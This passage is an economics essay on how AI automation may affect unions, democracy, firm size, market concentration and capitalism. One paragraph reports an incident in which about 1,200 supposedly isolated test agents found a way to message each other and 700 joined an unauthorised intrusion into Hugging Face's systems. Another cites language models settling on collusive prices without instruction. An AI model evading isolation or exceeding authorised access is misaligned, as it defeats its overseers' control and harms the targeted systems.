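Unions can try to win a larger share of the surplus, but AI clauses mostly make it harder or more expensive to replace people. American film and television actors ratified a four-year contract in June 2026 that allows producers to use AI performers only if they bring "significant additional value", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). Producers must notify the union and bargain over each use. If the two sides don't agree, the union can seek damages larger than a human actor's pay, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

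If producers expected such damages to cost them 30, the cost of AI in the bargaining example would rise from 50 to 80 and the wage from 45 to 60. How much they expect to pay is uncertain because the contract does not define "significant additional value". Some union members think the studios will face little constraint, and the union cannot strike over the issue until 2030 (*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*).

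A studio cannot give a screenwriter an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, according to *Know Your Rights*, a guide for members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA). Nor can it require writers to use AI. These protections date from 2023, after a long strike, and remain in the 2026 contract. Most minimum rates in that contract rise by about 11 per cent over four years, based on the yearly increases the WGA lists.

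In 2025, unions representing about 62,000 workers at the American health-care provider Kaiser Permanente sought a say in how managers choose and introduce AI (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026, *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*). The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers defined a problem that AI might solve. Managers replied that this could breach confidentiality and would be impractical in such a decentralised organisation.

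Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance Unions agreed on a task force of five managers and five union representatives, which hears about planned systems and can make recommendations but cannot veto them. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will also suggest uses for AI. Kochan and his co-authors call the agreement a landmark, though Kochan had himself presented a framework for worker involvement to both parties before the talks. The unions also won a 21.5 per cent pay rise over the life of the contracts, according to Maui Now's *Kaiser Permanente reports Alliance Unions ratify new contracts to deliver wage increases*. Few employers could copy the arrangement quickly, because it builds on a partnership that began in 1997.

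Other contracts restrict layoffs. Eastern Illinois University has promised not to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to the teachers' union AFT (2026). A contract for seven employees of a Washington bookshop allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace human labour (Labor Heritage Foundation, *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*, 2026).

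A ban on layoffs protects people who already have jobs. But so far employers seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring less, and a university can comply with the ban while leaving every vacancy unfilled. It may also be hard to prove that AI directly caused a layoff when the employer can point to a tight budget.

Many employers resist even these limits. Public-sector unions in Ontario have proposed AI clauses in contract talks, but an arbitration ruling there showed how strongly employers object, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). In the United States, only about one employee in ten belongs to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), published with a union federation's technology institute, calls for laws to make organising easier.

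Higher union membership might not be enough to protect jobs if a company that keeps its staff loses business to an automated rival. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) recommends agreements that cover a whole industry. These would stop domestic companies from undercutting one another by replacing staff with automation, but they would not stop foreign competitors from doing so.

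Workers without a union have some leverage while firms still need their help to introduce AI, but they lose it once the systems run without their help. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers by the company Software Finder, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026).

### The argument that democracy depends on workers

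If workers lost their leverage over employers, they could still vote for higher taxes on capital or stricter rules for its owners. Some writers fear that they would lose this power too. The argument starts from the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on why elites accepted democracy, and Ben Garfinkel (2021) applied it to automation in *Is Democracy a Fad?*:

1. Elites extended the vote because they needed workers or feared that they would revolt.
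2. Concessions such as higher wages were not enough, because elites could withdraw them once the danger had passed.
3. Democracy lasts because most people could still impose heavy costs on anyone who tried to end it.
4. Automation removes the need for workers, and automated police and armies remove the fear of revolt.
5. Elites can then ignore or abolish the vote, so democratic control of markets weakens.

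Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize the fear of revolt more than the need for labour. People without jobs can still riot, so the argument requires both halves of the fourth premise.

British farm labourers had political influence in the early 1830s even as employers needed them less. In the Swing riots of 1830–31, many of them smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots became more likely to elect politicians who favoured extending the vote, which Parliament did in 1832. However, the reform gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

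The first premise does not explain every extension of the vote. Women gained the vote in many countries where nobody expected them to revolt, and some governments extended it after wars that had required mass armies. If elites sometimes shared power out of principle or to win elections, democracy may depend less on workers' economic importance than the argument implies.

### The comparison with oil states

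Drago and Laine look for evidence in countries that already earn much of their income without most of their citizens' work. When a government depends on taxes from wages and ordinary businesses, it gains from building schools and roads because more productive citizens pay more tax. An oil-funded government needs only enough workers and infrastructure to extract the oil. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people, and call this the intelligence curse.

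Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman between 1971 and 2010, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers pay for welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an insurgency when he came to power in 1970. His government did not need to tax people, but it had to keep them from joining the rebels.

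This supports the claim that ordinary people can have power without being economically necessary. Drago and Laine reply that AI would help governments detect and defeat uprisings, and that a ruler who makes concessions can later return to repression. They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than its oil equivalent, because oil runs out and oil rulers still need human soldiers and officials.

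One suggestion is to track where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Such figures measure how much a government depends on one source of income, but they don't show how badly it treats its citizens, since Norway is one of the world's best-governed countries.

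Many studies find that oil does some harm to democracy, but Haber and Menaldo (2011), who followed individual countries over long periods, found no general effect. The harm may have begun only in the 1970s, when prices rose sharply and many governments nationalised their oil.

### Whether voters could keep their power

Norway is the main example for people who think democratic institutions would persist. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy with competent, honest officials for more than 60 years. Its public wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine accept that good government can overcome the resource curse, but doubt that many countries could match Norway's.

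Pensioners, a more familiar example, show that a group can keep political power for decades after leaving work. Employers need very few of them, yet they receive a large part of public spending in most rich democracies because they vote in large numbers. However, they depend on taxes that working people pay, so their position does not show what would happen if nobody's work were valuable.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found that no democracy fell between 1950 and 1990 in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. An automated economy would be far richer than that. But people's work was also valuable in all of those richer countries, so the historical record cannot show whether wealth or the value of work protected democracy.

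Trammell and Patel argue that people can have real power because they are able to cause destruction, as well as because they are needed for production, and that AI may put destructive power in more people's hands. They would want people to have enough of this power to demand a say in laws and in how society uses its resources, but not enough to bring society down. They compare this to how people took up going to the gym, rather than returning to physical labour, when work stopped keeping them fit.

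A strike gives workers leverage that they can use in moderation, because strikers lose their wages and the strike ends when they return to work. Trammell and Patel's example of destructive power is the threat to release a virus, which is hard to use in moderation and which any government would try to prevent. They do not describe a safer form that would survive automated policing. They show that mass power without mass employment is possible, but not how a society would arrange it.

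### Wealth and political influence

If owners could use their wealth to influence election results, they could get their way without abolishing elections. Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions and found that the views of rich people and business groups predicted what the government did, while average citizens' views had almost no separate effect. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the data and found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 per cent of the time.

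Recent elections offer mixed evidence on whether wealth buys political power. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and then received a role in the government. In April 2025, he and groups he funded spent about $20 million on a judicial election in Wisconsin, and their candidate lost by ten percentage points.

These cases come from a society in which most voters earn wages and wealth is much less concentrated than it might become under full automation. Donors with a far larger share of national income could afford to contest every election on that scale. They could also use a temporary majority to win lasting protection for private ownership. If the American constitution prohibited taxes on wealth, for example, repealing the ban would require approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

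## Whether markets or large organisations would coordinate production

Large firms could take over more of production from markets even if private owners kept their assets and most people kept their jobs. Competition and prices would then direct a smaller part of the economy. AI could ease the two problems that Hayek and Coase said have limited this shift: nobody can gather all the knowledge an economy needs, and large organisations are hard to manage.

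### Why a planner would lack the necessary knowledge

Hayek's reason comes from the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that under common ownership nobody would buy or sell machines and factories, so they would have no market prices and planners could not compare the costs of different ways of producing things. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) recounts Oskar Lange's reply in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods in shortage and lowering them for goods in surplus.

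Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a central planning board would learn what it needed to know. Much of that knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, who has surplus stock, or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and aggregate statistics omit them. Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances must make the decisions.

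These people also need to fit their decisions to everyone else's, and they can learn most of what they need from prices. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. Either way its price rises, so users economise on tin and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarce.

Hayek accepted planning as such, since every firm plans, but asked whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately, in competition. He described monopoly, in which an organised industry does the planning, as a halfway house between the two. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes, his argument assumes competition and property rights, so it supports a private monopoly little more than it supports a planning board.

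### Why one firm does not produce everything

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist because using markets is costly. He argued that one big firm doesn't produce everything mainly because management gets harder as a firm grows. Each additional activity costs more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm.

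AI could reduce both the cost of using markets and the cost of managing production within a firm. Suppose a carmaker spends 5 on negotiation and inspection for each batch of seats it buys, but would spend only 4 on extra management if it made them, so it makes them. If AI cuts the cost of using the market to 1 and the cost of management to 2, the carmaker will buy the seats instead, even though management costs half as much as before. Cheaper management makes firms larger only if management costs fall by more than the costs of buying and selling.

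### When central ownership becomes more efficient

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour central control because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, making it available to headquarters, and can process far more information than a human manager. A shopkeeper may know which customers love peppermint ice cream, but a large retailer can now work this out from sales data.

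The model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom runs a shop. No contract can cover everything, so people's effort to improve the business depends on what they expect to receive when they later divide the income. A manager who owns her shop could carry on without headquarters, which gives her a reason to put effort into it. If headquarters owns both shops, she loses this fallback, but headquarters can run the shops together.

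Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a given effort is worth when headquarters controls both shops than when it controls one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could obtain on her own. The parties divide income according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which the three could join the business. A manager's reward for extra effort is then:

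headquarters owns the shops: V/3 + λ × v/6

managers own the shops: V/3 + v/6 + α × v/2

V is what the effort adds when all three work together, and v is what it adds when the manager and headquarters have only her shop. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or:

λ > 1 + 3α

For example, a café manager might spend an hour learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. That hour is worth 10 to her shop with headquarters' help and 2 without it, so α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. Central ownership is more efficient if running both cafés together makes the hour worth more than 16. If the hour were worth 5 without headquarters' help, running them together would have to make it worth more than 25.

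The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Headquarters has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the shops as when it doesn't, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

In the model, Hayek's case is the one where nobody can transfer a manager's knowledge. Headquarters then cannot use a shop without its manager, so owning the shops would not strengthen headquarters' incentives and would only remove the managers' fallback. The managers should therefore own the shops. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition above applies again.

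Headquarters must also be able to handle all the information. With N shops, of which it can handle K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

| Shops that headquarters can handle, out of 100 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination gain needed if α is 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

As AI raises K, central ownership becomes efficient in businesses where the gain from coordination is small. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. The threshold of 6.0 is so high partly because the model includes no benefit from headquarters coordinating shops that it owns but cannot handle.

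### Early evidence and a reply

Retailing provides the clearest examples of companies using technology to centralise decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to set when each shop mixed its dough, which varieties it baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers there then chose what each store stocked.

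Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to growing concentration. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown, more in sales than in staff.

The two retailers' histories are good evidence that information technology can move decisions to headquarters. Concentration is weaker evidence, because a firm can grow for other reasons and still leave decisions to local managers. National figures can also mislead about competition. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021) that local concentration had fallen while national concentration rose, because a chain that opens a branch in a town often adds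 a competitor there. However, Smith and Ocampo (2025) found that local concentration in retailing had also risen.

Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to small businesses. Much of a franchise's success comes from knowledge held at headquarters, such as how to market products and manage supplies, while the franchise manual already covers the local routines. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand and control stock as well as a chain does. Small sellers on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, already share payment and logistics systems while making their own business decisions.

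Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also favour decentralisation when it makes headquarters' knowledge transferable. They still expect centralisation where shops depend heavily on one another. AI can give a restaurant owner a chain's expertise, but not the chain's bulk discounts or the sales records of a thousand other restaurants.

Goldfarb also doubts that a model of headquarters and managers supports conclusions about whole economies. The model contains only one business, so it can show when that business should centralise but not how many businesses will compete. Both sides cite the prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that one person will run a billion-dollar company alone. Such companies would put more of each firm's decisions in one person's hands, but they could also increase the number of firms.

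### How well AI agents work together

Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model competition between firms in *Organizing Intelligence*. They separate competence, which is how well an agent (a person or a copy of an AI system) does tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents build on one another's work. In their illustration, a firm with m agents has:

output per agent = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

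The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last term represents the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues, and c is the agents' average coordination. As long as c is below 1, output per agent peaks at:

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

| Coordination, c | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best size | 6 | 16.5 | 174 | no limit |
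| Output per agent at that size, if competence is 1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | approaches 5.8 |

Doubling competence would double the figures in the last row but leave the best sizes unchanged. AI could therefore become far better at individual tasks without making large firms more efficient than small ones.

Teams of people can also outperform an AI that is better than each of them. Suppose a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Suppose also that competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which gives more weight to the lower one. Each person working alone then has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both has a competence of 3, so it would outperform each person alone but not the team.

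In the example, 12 specialists work with two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but good at helping others work together. Running one copy of an AI costs 1, and a person can get 0.25 outside the market.

| | No AI | AI matches the average person | AI beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Coordinators' wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
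| Best size of an AI-only firm | none | about 7 | about 7 |

Everyone still has a job in all three cases, but cheap copies of the AI lower the price of what people produce. Coordinators end up earning more than specialists because they supply what the AI lacks.

### Why firms might shrink and then suddenly become very large

Firms could shrink at first if they replaced people with AI that did tasks better but coordinated worse. If coordination is 0.9 for people and 0.75 for AI, the best size is 16.5 for a firm of people, 9 for a firm that is half AI (with average coordination of 0.825), and 6 for an AI-only firm. These sizes count copies of the AI as well as people, so the number of employees would fall even faster.

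Better coordination makes firms grow again. When c, the measure of coordination, is 0.9, doubling the number of agents in a very large firm raises output by about 87 per cent, so two smaller firms could produce more than one large firm with the same total number of agents. Once c passes 1, doubling the agents more than doubles output, and at 1.1 the increase is about 114 per cent. The largest firm then has the lowest costs and can undercut the rest, provided the market is big enough to buy what it produces. If coordination keeps improving, that firm may later need fewer agents, because demand limits how much it can sell.

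Wages can fall abruptly as AI coordination improves. In one of Imas, Koh and Legg's examples, small human firms survive beside AI firms and keep wages above what people could get elsewhere. Once the measure of AI coordination passes 1, large AI firms drive out the human firms in a big enough market, and wages drop to what people could get elsewhere. A small group of employers can therefore support wages for many workers even if it produces only a small share of total output.

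However, workers can lose their jobs before giant firms appear. In another example, specialists can get 1 outside the market, and AI has a score of 4 at both tasks. When AI coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once, even though the best size for an AI-only firm is then only about 11 agents.

Current AI appears to be well below the threshold. Imas, Koh and Legg cite estimates by Ord (2026) which imply that doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by only about 39 to 60 per cent. They note that this leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have 25 per cent fewer employees and fewer layers of management than others of the same age. This fits the first stage of their account, although founders who choose to rely on AI may have wanted small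 companies anyway.

A firm might coordinate work better with AI agents than with people, because copies of one model can pass complete records to each other and share a single goal, whereas people forget details and have their own careers to consider. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the shared goal. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents could evidently act together, but they did not act as the testers intended, and a firm gains from coordination only if its agents pursue the firm's goals.

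Imas, Koh and Legg call their formula somewhat ad hoc and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. They expect regulation, limited capacity, supply contracts and competition among AI providers to prevent a single firm from taking over. The exact threshold should therefore be given little weight. The formula is more useful for showing that individual models could improve on benchmarks for years without affecting the structure of industries, and that a small improvement in how well models work together could then change it quickly.

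### Knowledge that trading creates

Both models assume the relevant knowledge already exists, so they leave out a stronger version of Hayek's objection, that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. In a later lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek compared markets to sports and examinations, which would be pointless if everyone knew beforehand who would do best. Nobody knows whether customers will pay for a new kind of restaurant until someone opens one.

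A planner would also change the economy it was trying to measure. An essay published by the Cosmos Institute argues that an economy depends on its participants' expectations, which shift as soon as a planner intervenes. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that headquarters will base next year's deliveries on this year's sales has a reason to report higher sales.

More computing power does not remove this difficulty. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning methods by experiment, but notes that allocating known goods differs from discovering new products and ways of organising production. A planning system could perform very well in such a test and still fail to invent new products such as the smartphone.

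A large firm can make discoveries too. It can test a product in ten towns before selling it everywhere, and AI could help it choose which ideas to test. But when firms are separate, someone with a new idea doesn't need approval from the people whose business it threatens. An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, but Kodak earned most of its money from film and was slow to sell digital cameras, so rivals took much of the market.

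The objection is therefore strong against planning a whole economy but much weaker against larger firms. One reader of the Cosmos Institute's essay made this point by comparing an ant colony with a human body. Neither has a central planner, but a body is far more centralised, and the reader said AI might make economies more like bodies.

### How a large private firm differs from a state planner

Walmart plans on a scale that resembles a small country's economy, but it uses prices that it did not set alone. Its managers can compare the cost of running their own lorries with a haulage company's quote. If they plan badly, customers can go elsewhere and investors can sell their shares. A ministry that ran all the shops could not make that comparison and would not face the same pressure to correct mistakes.

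As a firm grows, its position becomes more like that of a socialist planner. In *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), the economist Murray Rothbard extended to private firms Mises's argument that a socialist state cannot calculate costs without market prices. A firm that owned every steelworks and every user of steel would have no outside price for steel, so it could not tell whether its steelworks were wasting money. On this view, a single private firm producing everything would face the same problem as a socialist state. AI would help it process the figures but would not supply the missing prices.

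Firms and states also have different powers. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu argued that the danger of concentrated power would remain even if an AI could do all the necessary calculations. His example was the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In Acemoglu's view, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. A retailer cannot seize a farmer's harvest, but a retailer that was a region's only buyer could pay very little for it.

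As firms grow, managers take over some coordination from markets. The market system continues as long as customers, workers and suppliers can deal with someone else, so whether it continues depends more on how many real alternatives they have than on the size of the largest firm.

### Competition among AI suppliers

An economy could have thousands of competing firms that all depended on two or three suppliers of AI. High fixed costs push the industry in that direction. If a model cost $10 billion to develop, a company with 100 million customers would have to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million would have to recover $1,000. Suppliers also need to own or rent enormous amounts of computing equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for roughly three-quarters of the $957 billion that TrendForce expects nine large companies to spend in 2026.

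The supply of chips is more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies outside China use for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia kept about 75 per cent of its revenue after paying the direct costs of its products, a margin that strong competition would normally reduce. Its largest customers have responded by designing their own chips. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

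A few companies hold most of the market for AI models, but their ranking can change. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers in 2025 and estimated how much businesses spent on each company's models.

| Share of business spending on AI models | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
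| Google | 7% | 21% |

American competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares, and consider a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. These three companies alone bring the total to about 2,770 for 2025. But OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years, which would be unlikely if customers had no practical way to switch.

The rivals are less independent than they appear. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity and competes with it through Google's own models. Even if Anthropic took all of Google's customers, Alphabet would still receive some of the income.

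Financial figures for 2026 give mixed evidence about future profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have little free cash flow left, but this doesn't show that competition will erode their profits, because a monopolist building data centres this fast would also have little. At a required return of 8 per cent, Anthropic's first-day valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion implies that the company will eventually earn the equivalent of about $140 billion a year indefinitely. Many investors evidently expect AI companies to make large profits despite competition.

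According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as capable as the one behind the first version of ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The drop does not by itself demonstrate competition, because better chips and software lower costs, and even a monopolist usually passes on part of a fall in costs to sell more.

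Open-weight models give businesses better protection against high prices, because anyone can download them and run them on their own or rented equipment. If a business can run such a model for $10, and the leading commercial model saves it another $5 in mistakes, the supplier of the leading model can charge at most $15. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models. That small gap limits what suppliers can charge for ordinary work, but a three-month lead could be worth a great deal in drug research or finance.

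The protection also depends on decisions that customers do not control. A company that gives away its models may stop once it has a lead worth keeping, and governments may restrict the release of models that could help with cyberattacks. Users of open-weight models also need chips, so free models do little to limit the power of whoever controls scarce computing capacity.

Goldfarb argues that AI developers will be less able to centralise power if several competing models remain available, and that rules allowing open models could add to competitive pressure. Even with many AI suppliers, though, the firms that use AI may compete less with one another, without any of them growing larger. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive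 level without being instructed to collude. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) found higher profit margins at German petrol stations where two neighbouring competitors both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

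## Arguments that automation would undermine capitalism from within

Some economists think automation would lead capitalism to undermine itself. One argument is that firms that replace their workers lose their customers, and another is that they lose the source of their profits, which on this view is labor. Joseph Schumpeter expected capitalism to lose its defenders, and Yanis Varoufakis thinks platform owners have already replaced capitalism. The first two arguments are hard to reconcile, since owners earn more than they will spend in the first and too little in the second.

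### Whether anyone would buy the output

The Swiss economist Sismondi argued in *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819) that industry was producing more than badly paid workers could buy. To mock economists who cared only about output, he imagined the king of England alone on his island, turning a crank while automata did all the country's work.

The modern argument is that workers buy much of what firms sell, automation reduces their wages, and owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. If so, sales must fall, and firms end up with goods that workers cannot afford.

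*The AI Layoff Trap* explains why firms might keep automating even if they foresee the lost sales. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, because its former employee bought mostly from other firms. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income. For a job that pays 100, the firm saves 70 and the industry loses 35 in sales.

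With ten equal firms, each bears 3.5 of that loss. A firm deciding alone therefore expects to gain 66.5 before the cost of installing the AI, while the ten together gain only 35. If each additional job is harder to automate than the last, the firms will automate almost twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. If workers instead spent 90 per cent of their income on the industry's goods and recovered nothing after losing their jobs, the industry would lose 90 in sales for every 70 it saved. Each firm would still gain from its own decision to automate, even though all of them would be worse off once they all did so.

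The paper's example is the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. As customers, those workers can have accounted for only a tiny part of its sales.

However, the basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's goods. The paper finds that firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their profits on those goods, but the larger claim that an automated economy would run out of buyers depends heavily on the assumption. Everything an economy sells provides income for someone. Suppose output is 100, workers earn and spend 60, and owners earn 40, of which they consume 20 and invest 20. If automation leaves workers with 10, owners receive 90. All the output is still sold if owners spend the 90 on consumption and new machines.

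The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky gave an extreme version of this reply in 1905. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one, who used them to make more machines and consumer goods for the capitalists. He argued that capital could keep growing even if the working class disappeared.

The AI boom already works partly this way. Five companies were expected to invest $755 billion in 2026, and that spending is demand for chips, buildings and electricity that does not depend on shoppers' wages that year. But owners may not always want to invest what they don't consume. If they try to save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates have to fall, and if rates can't fall far enough, sales and employment fall instead. The danger would be greatest if companies cut data centre spending after AI had already reduced wages.

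The argument therefore describes a serious risk of recession, which governments and central banks can act to reduce, but not an inevitable collapse. An economy that produced mainly for owners, making more yachts and computers and fewer cheap family cars, could keep private ownership and competition.

### When the young earn too little to save

Automation can also make later generations worse off in an economy where everything produced is sold. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, model an economy in which people live for two periods. The young own nothing and do unskilled work. They spend half their wages and invest the rest in machines and their own skills, which provide their income when they are old. Machines compete with the young but make the skills of the old more valuable. Because machines and skills last for only one period, each generation must pay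 for new ones out of its wages.

output = 10 × (young workers + u × machines)^0.6 × skills^0.4

The number of young workers is 1, and u is how much work one machine does compared with one young worker. (The paper prints 0.5 for the first exponent, but its results require 0.6.) In the example, u rises unexpectedly from 1 to 10.

| | Before | When machines improve | One period later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
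| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Wage of the young | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income of the old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |

People who are old when the machines improve receive almost four times as much as they would have, and spend it all. The young earn half as much as before, so they save half as much, which leaves the economy with fewer machines and skills in the next period. In the long run, output is a quarter higher than at the start, but wages are 60 per cent lower.

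The "misery" in the paper's title applies mainly to youth. A member of a later generation consumes about 1 when young and 20.6 when old, compared with 2.6 and 13 before, so total lifetime consumption rises. Sachs and Kotlikoff still count these people as about a fifth worse off, because the paper's measure of wellbeing gives a large proportional loss in youth more weight than a smaller proportional gain in old age. Under the same formulas, later generations would gain if people cared enough about old age to save more than two-thirds of their wages.

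The result also depends on the old spending their whole windfall. In Caballero's model of an investment boom, by contrast, the owners who gain from AI do the saving. Trammell and Patel suggest that parents might respond to automation by giving their children more money long before they die. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that every generation could be better off if a government took some of the machines from the old and paid the income from them to the young.

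In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues ask whether people who lose good work to machines could become unable to buy what the machines produce. In their model they can, because a larger supply of goods reduces demand over time, and under some conditions everyone is worse off in the long run. Unlike in *The AI Layoff Trap*, demand falls because each generation starts out poorer, not because firms misjudge their sales. Limiting intellectual property rights to share the gains can make matters worse.

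In these models, more automation does not always do more harm. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when people save little. In some versions of its model, a small improvement in robots leaves people worse off, but a large one makes them better off in the long run. The effects of modest automation may therefore be a poor guide to those of transformative AI.

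Recent American data look a little like the second column of the table, with weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations and large gains for older shareholders. But each period in the model lasts about half an adult life, so a few years of data cannot show whether lower wages will leave the next generation with less capital.

### Marx's falling rate of profit

In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894, Karl Marx argued that replacing workers with machines lowers the rate of profit. In his theory only labour creates new value, while a machine merely passes on its own cost to the product. Profit comes from the surplus, which is the value that workers add beyond their wages. As firms spend more on machinery, the surplus from each worker has to cover a larger outlay:

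profit rate = surplus ÷ (machinery and materials + wages)

In Marx's example, wages and the surplus are both 100, so the profit rate falls from 67 to 20 per cent when spending on machinery and materials rises from 50 to 400. Firms mechanise anyway because the first to do so cuts its costs while still selling at the old price, until rivals copy it. Marx also listed forces that could slow the fall, such as cheaper machinery. In notebooks from 1857–58 he went further, writing that once labour is no longer the main source of wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down".

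The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that the conclusion does not follow if real wages stay the same. Firms adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices. He showed that once prices have adjusted and all industries earn the same return, that return will not be lower than before.

In a hypothetical economy that grows only grain, firms use seed and labour to produce 100 tonnes a year and pay wages in grain. A new method needs more seed but only a quarter of the workers.

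| | Old method | New method, same wage per worker | New method, wages keep up with productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Seed (tonnes) | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Wages (tonnes) | 40 | 10 | 27 |
| Profit (tonnes) | 20 | 30 | 13 |
| Profit rate | 25% | 43% | 15% |
| Workers' share of output after replacing seed | 67% | 25% | 67% |

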